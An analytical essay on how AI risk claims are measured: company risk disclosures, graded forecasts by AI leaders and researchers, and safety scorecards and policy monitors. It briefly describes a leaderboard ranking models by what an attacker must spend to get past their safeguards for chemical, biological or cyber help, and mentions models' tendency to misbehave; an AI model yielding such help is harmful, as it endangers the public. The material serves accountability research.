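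The method depends heavily on the language models' judgement. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to fill in. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers. Speakers left values implicit more often than other kinds of premise, so the finding that values matter little in this dispute is less certain than the finding about forecasts and causes. The guests of one podcast are also an unrepresentative sample, and most don't run AI companies.

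### What companies tell their shareholders

UK law requires companies to describe their principal risks in their annual reports, whereas interviews carry few legal consequences for the speaker. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) analysed 9,821 such reports from 1,362 listed companies. A keyword search found 24,189 passages about AI, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled each by what it described, such as the company's use of AI, a risk or a past harm. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

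Most of these mentions have little content. Jaworski and Sutton counted a passage as substantive only if it described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. In 2025, 4.3% of reports met that standard, about a tenth of those that mentioned a risk. A list of quotations from the rest could be long, but readers would learn almost nothing from it except that companies acknowledge AI risk.

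The researchers tested the model's labels against one annotator's on 474 passages. The model found 97% of the true risk passages, and 82% of its risk labels were correct. The annotator reconsidered every disagreement after seeing the model's answer, which probably made the agreement look better than it was. The model labelled 40 passages in the sample as past harms, and all 40 labels were wrong. The researchers therefore reviewed every passage with that label by hand, and found only seven reports in the whole collection that disclosed a harm.

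These companies mean something different by risk than Altman or Amodei do. The most common categories in 2025 were competition and cybersecurity, and none of the study's ten categories covers extinction or loss of human control. Charting the rise to 41.2% as growing concern about existential risk would therefore be misleading.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings with the US securities regulator. It checks each incident against the risks disclosed in the filings' risk factors section. As records of what happened, it uses passages on lawsuits and investigations, along with filings that announce particular events. The search terms include names such as Autopilot and robotaxi, because companies often describe an AI system without calling it AI. The comparison lets a researcher check whether a company had warned its investors about the kind of harm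 that occurred, which analyzing the company's words alone could not show.

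## Leaders' forecasts checked against what happened

A company leader's forecast about AI can be checked if it has a date, unlike much of what leaders say about the technology. Several people and groups now keep public records of dated forecasts and grade them when the date arrives. The grades depend on how the leader worded the forecast, and often on choices the grader makes afterwards.

### What a grader needs

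Grading a forecast fairly requires its exact words and date, a deadline, and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. A stated probability also helps, because if the event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 55% chance was less wrong than someone who gave it 95%.

Few remarks include all of this. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong post in a yearly series, quotes Elon Musk's 2024 forecast that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". The forecast has a deadline but no test for "smarter". Taylor rated it mostly false and added that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 on AGI by the end of 2025, defining AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. Taylor marked his forecast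 false without further comment.

Sceptics can be just as vague. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) publicly records its author's doubts about rapid progress so that the author can get credit if they prove right. But its first prediction is that "nothing particularly scary happens", and people will disagree about whether that came true however 2027 goes.

### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. He added that in twelve months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...", although programmers would still have to specify the design (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, transcript, 2025).

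The deadline was therefore 10 September 2025 at the latest. The scope is less clear, because Amodei introduced the remark with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own experience, but he was answering a question about employment in general. He gave no probability for this forecast. The "maybe 70 or 80 percent" he gave a few minutes earlier was his confidence in a different claim, that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years.

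Journalists chose the broad reading of the forecast. Fortune (2025) reported it as "90% of all the code produced". Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Will Take Over Coding in 12 Months* (2025) opened by saying AI "will write all code for software engineers within a year" and quoted the word "may" only later in the article.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) collects Amodei's later statements. In September he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

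Redwood, an AI safety research group, took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone, which it called the charitable reading. Amodei had not given a resolution criterion, so Redwood wrote one. It counts code that employees merge into a shared code base, if human staff do or might have done that sort of work. It probably leaves out scripts that someone runs once, and it excludes data that AI systems generate for training. The next table applies this criterion and three alternatives. The figure for all software comes from the AI Prophecy Index (2025), an online ledger with partly AI-written assessments, and the others are Redwood's estimates from about a month after the deadline.

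| What "the code" covers | AI's estimated share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All production software | 27–41% | False |
| Merged code across Anthropic | About 50% | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Unclear |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | True |

The forecast failed on both of its most natural readings. Redwood's 50% rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff, so outsiders can't check it, but Amodei's own answer to Benioff also falls short of 90% across the company. Jessica Taylor also ruled the forecast "False in the relevant sense", but her reason was that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. That is too harsh on Amodei, since a share of "the code" most obviously means a share of the lines.

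Nobody can mark the twelve-month part false, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen. A ledger should list it as ungradable.

Redwood thought the 90% mark would take nine to 15 months, so it considered the forecast wrong by months rather than years. It was more troubled that Amodei had called the forecast true and never clearly corrected himself, since he has an incentive to seem right and to make AI progress look fast. It suggested that Anthropic publish the figure and how it was counted in an official document, such as the report that accompanies a new model. Redwood also worried that its criticism would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and promised to praise those who made them.

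Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it is several times longer than the entire period covered by the forecast about code.

### Sixty-nine forecasts and their authors' verdicts

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The following edition grades each as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a one-line reason. A partial is a forecast that was right about the direction but wrong about a specific condition, such as the size of a deal or the company involved.

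Of the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were scored as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. The scoring method matters most for the latest batch, where two hits, five partial hits and three misses give 20% on full hits alone and 45% with half credit.

The authors admit that they are judging their own work and advise readers to treat partials with suspicion. Their defence is that anyone who finds a verdict generous can see the evidence and dispute it. The full list, on the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), does make that possible, and some of the hits look doubtful:

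- The 2021 edition predicted that a certain kind of image-recognition model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. The authors gave themselves a hit for a model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, so it met neither condition.
- The 2023 edition predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of a leading American chart or Spotify's list of top hits. The reason given for the hit is that one song had already done so, and that another had reached number 27 in Germany.
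- The 2022 edition predicted investment of over $100 million in "dedicated AI Alignment organisations". The authors counted Anthropic, which had raised up to $4 billion, although Anthropic's main business is building and selling frontier models.

If all three were no longer counted as hits, the strict rate would fall from 48% to 43%. Some partials are also doubtful. One went to a prediction that regulators would investigate a media company over the 2024 US election, with the explanation, "Not yet, but there's still time."

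The authors also promise never to edit a forecast's original wording. Yet a note on one entry discloses that the 2024 edition broadened a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, changing the verb to "acquires or builds". They judged it a hit, partly because large cloud companies were building their own chips, but that verdict applies to the new wording rather than the original.

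The State of AI Report grades its own predictions strictly on timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. It marked the prediction a miss in 2019 and did not revise that grade, even though chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022.

### Hit rates and Brier scores

State of AI objects to comparing its 48% hit rate with a coin flip, because most of its forecasts concern unusual events. Some certainly do, but others were safer, and the hit rate gives them all the same weight. In 2021 the report predicted that ASML, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines, would reach a market value of $500 billion, and a year later the company was worth about $165 billion. In 2019 it predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader, Waymo, drove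 1.45 million.

Suppose Ana forecasts ten events of a kind that happens 95% of the time, and nine happen. Ben forecasts ten of a kind that happens 20% of the time, and five happen. Ana's hit rate is 90% and Ben's is 50%. But anyone could have matched Ana by assuming things would go as usual, while Ben's events happened two and a half times as often as such events normally do.

If both had stated probabilities, a grader could use the Brier score:

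Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The grader averages the scores, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Suppose Ana said 95% for each of her events and Ben said 50% for each of his.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% |
| Average Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Score from always stating the usual rate | 0.09 | 0.34 |

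Ana's score is still lower than Ben's because her questions were easier. The last row corrects for that. Ana did no better than someone who knew only how often such events happen, while Ben did considerably better. Brier scores are therefore useful for comparing people who answered the same questions, or one person with a simple baseline.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast, among other things, whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. The medians were on the right side of 50% for two of the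 three questions, but the one confident error made the average much worse. Three related questions about one company are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

Survey respondents also forecast a fourth rating, for persuasion, with a median of 40%. OpenAI then removed the category from its framework, so the question could not be resolved, which is a risk for any forecast that depends on a company's own categories.

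None of this helps with most leaders' forecasts, because they don't include probabilities. Redwood tried to supply one for Amodei by assuming that "three to six months" meant a median of four and a half months, which implies about a 65% chance by the sixth month. That would give him a Brier score of 0.42, but the 65% is Redwood's guess.

### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the AI Futures Project. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), his co-author Lifland defends the scenario's detail. He says a vague story is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely.

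The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measured how fast AI was progressing relative to the AI 2027 scenario, rather than counting hits and misses. If the scenario predicted that reaching some level would take six months and it actually took twelve, progress on that item was 0.5 times the predicted pace. The February grading put overall progress on the numerical predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace.

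The predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Progress on METR's time horizons was either 1.04 or 0.66 times as fast as predicted. The higher figure uses a central run of the forecasting model, and the lower one uses the graph shown to readers, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the lower figure, but the forecasters disclosed both.

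Averaging over all 15 individual predictions gave a better result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the authors thought was too much weight for one subject, so they averaged by category instead. Their choice of the less flattering number is some evidence of good faith.

The AI Futures Project argued, in a reply to a reader, that the score for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software work, was too harsh. A METR trial had led it to lower its estimate of uplift for early 2025, when its scenario starts. By the end of the year, uplift had only reached about the level it originally estimated for the start. The item therefore scored very low, even though uplift may have grown at about the expected rate. One of the scenario's authors also clarified a score on the blog Second Thoughts. The blog had cited 80% as the score for revenue,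 but that figure averaged revenue, which was ahead of the forecast, with company valuation.

By August, the estimate had risen to 70–90% of the predicted pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The two estimates aren't directly comparable because the forecasters had removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and SWE-bench Verified had been among the worst misses. Removing them makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but not for judging how well the forecasters predicted 2025. They kept their biggest error, a forecast of how prominent AI would become in public opinion, but questioned whether they had picked the wrong survey question.

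The written parts of the scenario are harder to grade. The AI Futures Project conceded that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when the scenario was published. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project found that the real lead was closer to zero to two months. A reader of the project's LessWrong post pointed out that claims about whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intended, are nearly untestable until something goes wrong.

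### Which forecasts get into a ledger

Jessica Taylor's post grades 12 forecasts about 2025. She judged one correct, by the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus, and one partly correct. Nine of the other ten overestimated what AI would do. She calls her collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect AI to impress.

Deadlines make this bias worse because short-term forecasts are settled first. A claim that AI will do something within six months can be marked wrong after six months, but a claim that AGI is decades away stays open for decades unless AGI arrives sooner. A new tracker will therefore contain mostly failed forecasts by optimists, regardless of who turns out to be right.

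The AI Prophecy Index tracks 56 predictions by three researchers, Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra, and its hit rate includes only claims it considers resolved. Its stated policy is to mark a prediction right or wrong only when the public record is specific enough, and readers are advised to check the linked sources. Yet it marks as confirmed a forecast that big technology companies would have $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. The evidence given is that three cloud businesses together took in over $270 billion, but much of that money pays for ordinary storage and computing.

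Many forecasts proved too cautious, though these receive less attention. Respondents to Epoch's survey were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Yet they predicted combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the gap, but Epoch calculated that even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected a top score of 62% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the actual top score was 82%. Some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

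A 2021 essay by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*, also predicted some events too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got everything right, then lists exceptions. He predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to praise the record of Kokotajlo, its lead author, but he still reported these errors.

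Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. In November 2026, Zvi (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which is one of those problems. McLau's forecast is still false, since it was for a different family of models and an earlier year, but its failure did not mean that such a result was far off.

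### Milestones that move

AGI is an especially poor resolution criterion, because speakers mean different things by it and the meaning has shifted. Henry Papadatos, head of the non-profit SaferAI, said in January 2026 that the term made sense when AI systems only played chess or Go, but means less now that systems are already fairly general (HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026). David Patterson, quoted in Jessica Taylor's list, requires AI that can do all jobs, so a model could prove theorems well enough to meet Taelin's definition and still fail Patterson's. The full text of one open forecast for 2027 in the State of AI Report is "AGI 2027," which doesn't define the term.

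The AI Futures Project's main coding forecast predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. This definition is specific, but no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess which it would keep. The milestone is also slightly easier to reach than the "superhuman coder" in the project's original scenario, so treating the two as the same would make the forecast look better than it was.

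Since August 2026, the project's dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. The project considers this more informative than guessing how much governments will intervene. But if anyone does slow development, a date that passes without an automated coder won't count as a miss.

The forecast dates have moved in both directions. Jessica Taylor gives the rough median at the time *AI 2027* came out as 2028, a year later than the date in the scenario. In January 2026, HotNews.ro reported, following The Guardian, that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and that the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s. The article made the change look larger than it was by measuring it from the scenario's 2027 instead of the 2028 median. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median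 for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

That update followed a METR report from inside Anthropic. Zvi (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but complained that forecasters should have made much of that change months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed. He also thought some were now overreacting. A ledger can test such complaints only if it keeps and grades every dated version of a forecast, because a forecaster who revises often enough will always seem nearly right when only the latest version is kept.

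## Safety scorecards and monitors of company policy

A company's safety promises stay in force until the company changes them. Many of these promises are in safety frameworks, documents in which a company states what dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. A scorecard is a table of companies' grades on criteria chosen by its author, often based on evidence from these frameworks. A policy monitor records changes to the frameworks' wording.

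### From a document to a grade

A grader first has to break a broad question, such as whether a safety framework is good, into smaller ones. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks on seven criteria, each from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), with 21 indicators to make the criteria concrete.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI went into much finer detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They marked the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Each mark comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

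One criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75% because its framework describes a similar post in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it, and the other eight companies got nothing. The grader then multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results:

total = (weight 1 × mark 1) + (weight 2 × mark 2) + …

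The weights add up to 1 and express how much each criterion matters. They can determine which company ranks higher, as the grades for Meta and Alibaba Cloud in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) show. The institute grades companies in six domains on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Domain | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
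| Risk Assessment | D+ (1.3) | F (0) |
| Current Harms | D- (0.7) | C- (1.7) |
| Safety Frameworks | C- (1.7) | D- (0.7) |
| Existential Safety | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance and Accountability | D+ (1.3) | D- (0.7) |
| Information Sharing | D+ (1.3) | D (1.0) |
| **Total with equal weights** | **1.05** | **0.68** |
| **Total with half the weight on Current Harms** | **0.91** | **1.09** |

The institute weights all domains equally, which puts Meta clearly ahead of Alibaba. Someone who cares most about harm that AI is already doing might give Current Harms half the weight and each other domain a tenth, which puts Alibaba ahead. The order switches when Current Harms counts for about 40%. Reviewers marked Meta down for its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding, while Alibaba's models did better than they expected on safety benchmarks. Neither set of weights is a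 mistake, because how much those findings should count against Meta's more detailed safety framework is a question of values.

These totals are lower than the published scores of 1.32 and 0.87 because letter grades leave out fractions of a point. The institute appears to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C, although the full report lists it as a C+ in one place. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition because it was 0.02 points short of the 2.3 needed to keep that grade.

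Rounding also puts Z.ai one place above Alibaba, by 0.88 to 0.87, although Alibaba's letter grade is the same or better in every domain. The two companies are best treated as tied.

### A scorecard by one person

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 as an unfunded project with no organisation behind it. He listed steps that AI companies could take to make their work safer and used public information to score several companies on them. He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, and AI Lab Watch announced a companion site that analyses companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. Neither site has had an update since September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

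A single author can apply one standard consistently and change it without a committee, but the criteria are also one person's choice. When the first version ranked Anthropic and OpenAI as the least bad companies, a commenter objected that it left out their incentives. A company whose whole business is frontier AI may have more reason to rush than a laboratory inside a large technology company with other sources of income. This difference could matter more than many of the listed actions, but it is much harder to score.

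Another commenter believed that Google protected its models from theft better than its rivals did. Stein-Perlman agreed, but could find no objective criteria, based on public information, that would show it. His scorecard therefore gave Google less credit for this protection than he thought it deserved.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and regarded the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than nothing. One of the site's designers added that readers would face a huge amount of prose without the numbers, and that a table shows where companies differ most.

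That is a good argument for having a table, but a weaker one for giving exact percentages. Another reader asked what a score of 37% would mean. It means 37% of the available points on the author's list, and a different list can give a very different result. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence once gave Google DeepMind 75% for how well its published policies matched a list of practices from the British government. In 2025 SaferAI gave the same company 20%. The first list included controls on training data, while SaferAI compared companies with the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that DeepMind's safety practices got worse.

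### Grades from a panel

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, he expected someone to build a version better at getting public attention, with recognised experts and the backing of a credible organisation. The AI Safety Index fits that description. Its summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies with 37 indicators.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmarks and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside volunteer experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. They judged companies against absolute standards rather than against one another, and the institute averaged their grades.

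| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
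| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

These results are best quoted from the institute's own table. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an agency story, mistakenly swaps two companies, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

The four companies that did not answer the survey finished in the bottom four places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because it gives the reviewers evidence they could not get elsewhere and is itself one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of the eight companies in the winter 2025 edition took part. Five of nine did in 2026, and xAI had stopped answering.

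Another of the ten indicators is whether the company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A company could publish everything it knows about its models and still lose credit for disagreeing with that policy. I think the indicator belongs in a separate column for policy positions, because it is a poor measure of how openly a company shares information.

The choice of reviewers raises a similar problem. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement. The institute replies that it chose people for their expertise and checked for conflicts of interest. That check covers financial interests, but experts without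 any still have opinions about which dangers matter and which remedies work.

The reviewers' opinions probably matter most in Existential Safety, where six companies failed and none scored above a D+. One reviewer rejected interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another panel might have given companies more credit for that research. But pessimistic reviewers probably don't fully explain the low grades, because the panel judged that even the three best companies had no explicit strategy for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

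In the index, each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators within a domain. This lets experts use their judgement, but because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, a reader can't tell whether a C means everyone gave a C or half the panel gave a B and half a D. On whistleblowing, for instance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that none of the three had any reported cases of retaliation. Publishing the spread of grades without names would protect the reviewers and show how far the panel agreed.

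### Sixty-five questions about the same document

SaferAI's ratings are narrower than the index because they cover only what a company's framework commits it to. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The companies did not need to take part because the scores were based on text they had already published.

The study's standard comes from risk management in other dangerous industries. A company should first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then choose a measurable warning sign, such as a certain score on a test of biological knowledge, and a measurable level of protection that must be in place once a model reaches that score. If the company can't provide the protection, it should stop. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words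 such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

To find out how much of this is feasible today, the researchers calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best performer on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the hypothetical company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no scientific breakthrough, but seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

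A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would still score only 54%, which shows how demanding the standard is. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. Anthropic's 34% is best read as a measure of how far it falls short of the scorecard's standard, not of how often its precautions work.

A high score for a document may also be weak evidence of what the company does, because the study counts commitments on paper and does not check whether the company keeps them. Such scores can understate a company's safety work as well as overstate it. In 2025 Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google had scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. In the AI Safety Index, by contrast, Meta's whistleblowing policy got reasonable marks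 for quality, but the panel criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from disparaging it.

A written commitment gives outsiders something to check. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and a scorecard that rewards precise promises works against that incentive.

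Some trackers test companies' models instead of grading their policies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI tried to get past the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. The leaderboard ranks the models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A company can't improve its ranking by rewriting a policy. But the test can't show whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop a launch, which a safety framework should specify.

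Anthropic ranks first in both SaferAI's study and the AI Safety Index, but the results aren't independent. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the index's Safety Frameworks domain and received SaferAI's underlying evidence, though its own panel did the grading. The index's list of companies' safety research starts from AI Lab Watch's list.

### Companies' own promises as the criteria

A grader can avoid imposing its own view of what matters by holding companies to their own promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. The Seoul Tracker, run by a watchdog group called the Midas Project, follows whether they have done so. Part of this assessment is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a company has published a framework at all. Mistral signed the Seoul agreement, and the AI Safety Index found that the company still had no framework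 two years later.

It is easy to verify that a company has published a framework, but a promise to publish one barely specifies how good it must be. All 12 companies that SaferAI rated had published a framework, and half scored 18% or less. A tracker that gave full marks for publication would treat frameworks that scored 8% and 34% as equal.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies got zero.

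Each of those zeros means that the researchers, who could score only what was public, found no evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may still guard its models well and have good reasons for not publishing the details.

When a tracker grades companies against their own promises, a company that promised nothing can't fail, and one that made ambitious promises may look worse than one that made easy ones. Trackers of promises should therefore show who signed each commitment and leave a blank entry for companies that didn't, so that readers don't mistake a short list of promises for a clean record.

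### Transparency and its price

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers only on what they disclose, including how they obtained their training data and how people use their models. It uses 100 indicators. For the first edition, in October 2023, researchers searched for public information about ten developers, and the average score was 37. For the second, in May 2024, they asked developers to submit reports. Fourteen took part, and the average rose to 58. In the third edition, at the end of 2025, the average fell to 40.

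The three averages partly reflect companies opening up and then closing again, but they also reflect changes in method. Part of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies directly, which drew out information they had not published before. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and graded some companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14. The averages are therefore not directly comparable, and the safest comparison is between one company's answers to the same question in different editions.

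IBM led the 2025 edition with 95, although it is not a frontier developer. That is a reasonable result for an index that measures disclosure rather than safety. A company could score well by thoroughly describing a dangerous product.

Disclosure can count against a company on scorecards that try to measure safety. OpenAI was the only company that told the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to its own staff's use of new models. It said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute's report criticises this, and one of its main recommendations to OpenAI is to evaluate the risks of internal use earlier. The other companies may have done the same or worse, but they did not disclose this information, so the reviewers had nothing specific to criticise.

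The grades suggest that companies still benefit overall from disclosure. OpenAI shared the top letter grade in Risk Assessment and got a B- for Information Sharing, while companies that disclosed little mostly failed Risk Assessment and got a D or D- for Information Sharing. The panel also gave Alibaba credit for reporting its models' tendency to misbehave. A scorecard could better protect the incentive to disclose by marking each undisclosed practice as "unknown" and never ranking "unknown" above a disclosed weakness.

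Mistral releases its models' weights, so customers can run and modify the models themselves and add whatever safety controls they need. It told Axios that the index penalises this approach, and that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the AFP news agency that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to the survey.

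The objection is partly right, and Tegmark's reply doesn't answer it. One indicator asks whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, which no company can reliably do once customers have downloaded the model. But open weights can't explain most of Mistral's result. They don't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had neither. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and both finished above Mistral.

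### Watching the text of a policy

A scorecard published twice a year can miss when a company changed a promise, and its readers may never see the earlier wording. Monitors such as The Midas Project's Watchtower track these changes by storing dated copies of a company's policy pages and comparing each new copy with the last. Software can mark added or deleted words, but a person has to decide whether the change matters.

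The amount of text a company changes in its safety policy is a poor guide to how important the changes are. If "we will pause training" becomes "we will consider pausing training", comparison software marks two altered words, although the company has given up a commitment. If the company reorders the document and updates job titles, the software may mark hundreds of changes that add no new commitments. Listing every promise in the old version and looking for each one in the new version is more useful.

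Companies could make changes to their safety policies much easier to assess by listing them and explaining the reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They point out that without that information, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible adjustment or a retreat from the commitment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known test of policy tracking. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would now consider a pause only under conditions that depend on its competitors, including whether it has a significant lead over them. Because the new version was a comprehensive rewrite, a word-by-word comparison would have marked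 most of the document as changed, and someone had to read both versions to find what had happened to the pledge.

Anthropic argued that a developer that stops while less careful rivals carry on may leave the world less safe. The argument is coherent, and a company that believes it has some reason to change course. But the earlier pledge was valuable because it did not depend on what competitors did. The AI Safety Index's reviewers also found weakened pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They warned that letting every company relax its standards when others do could lead to a race to the bottom.

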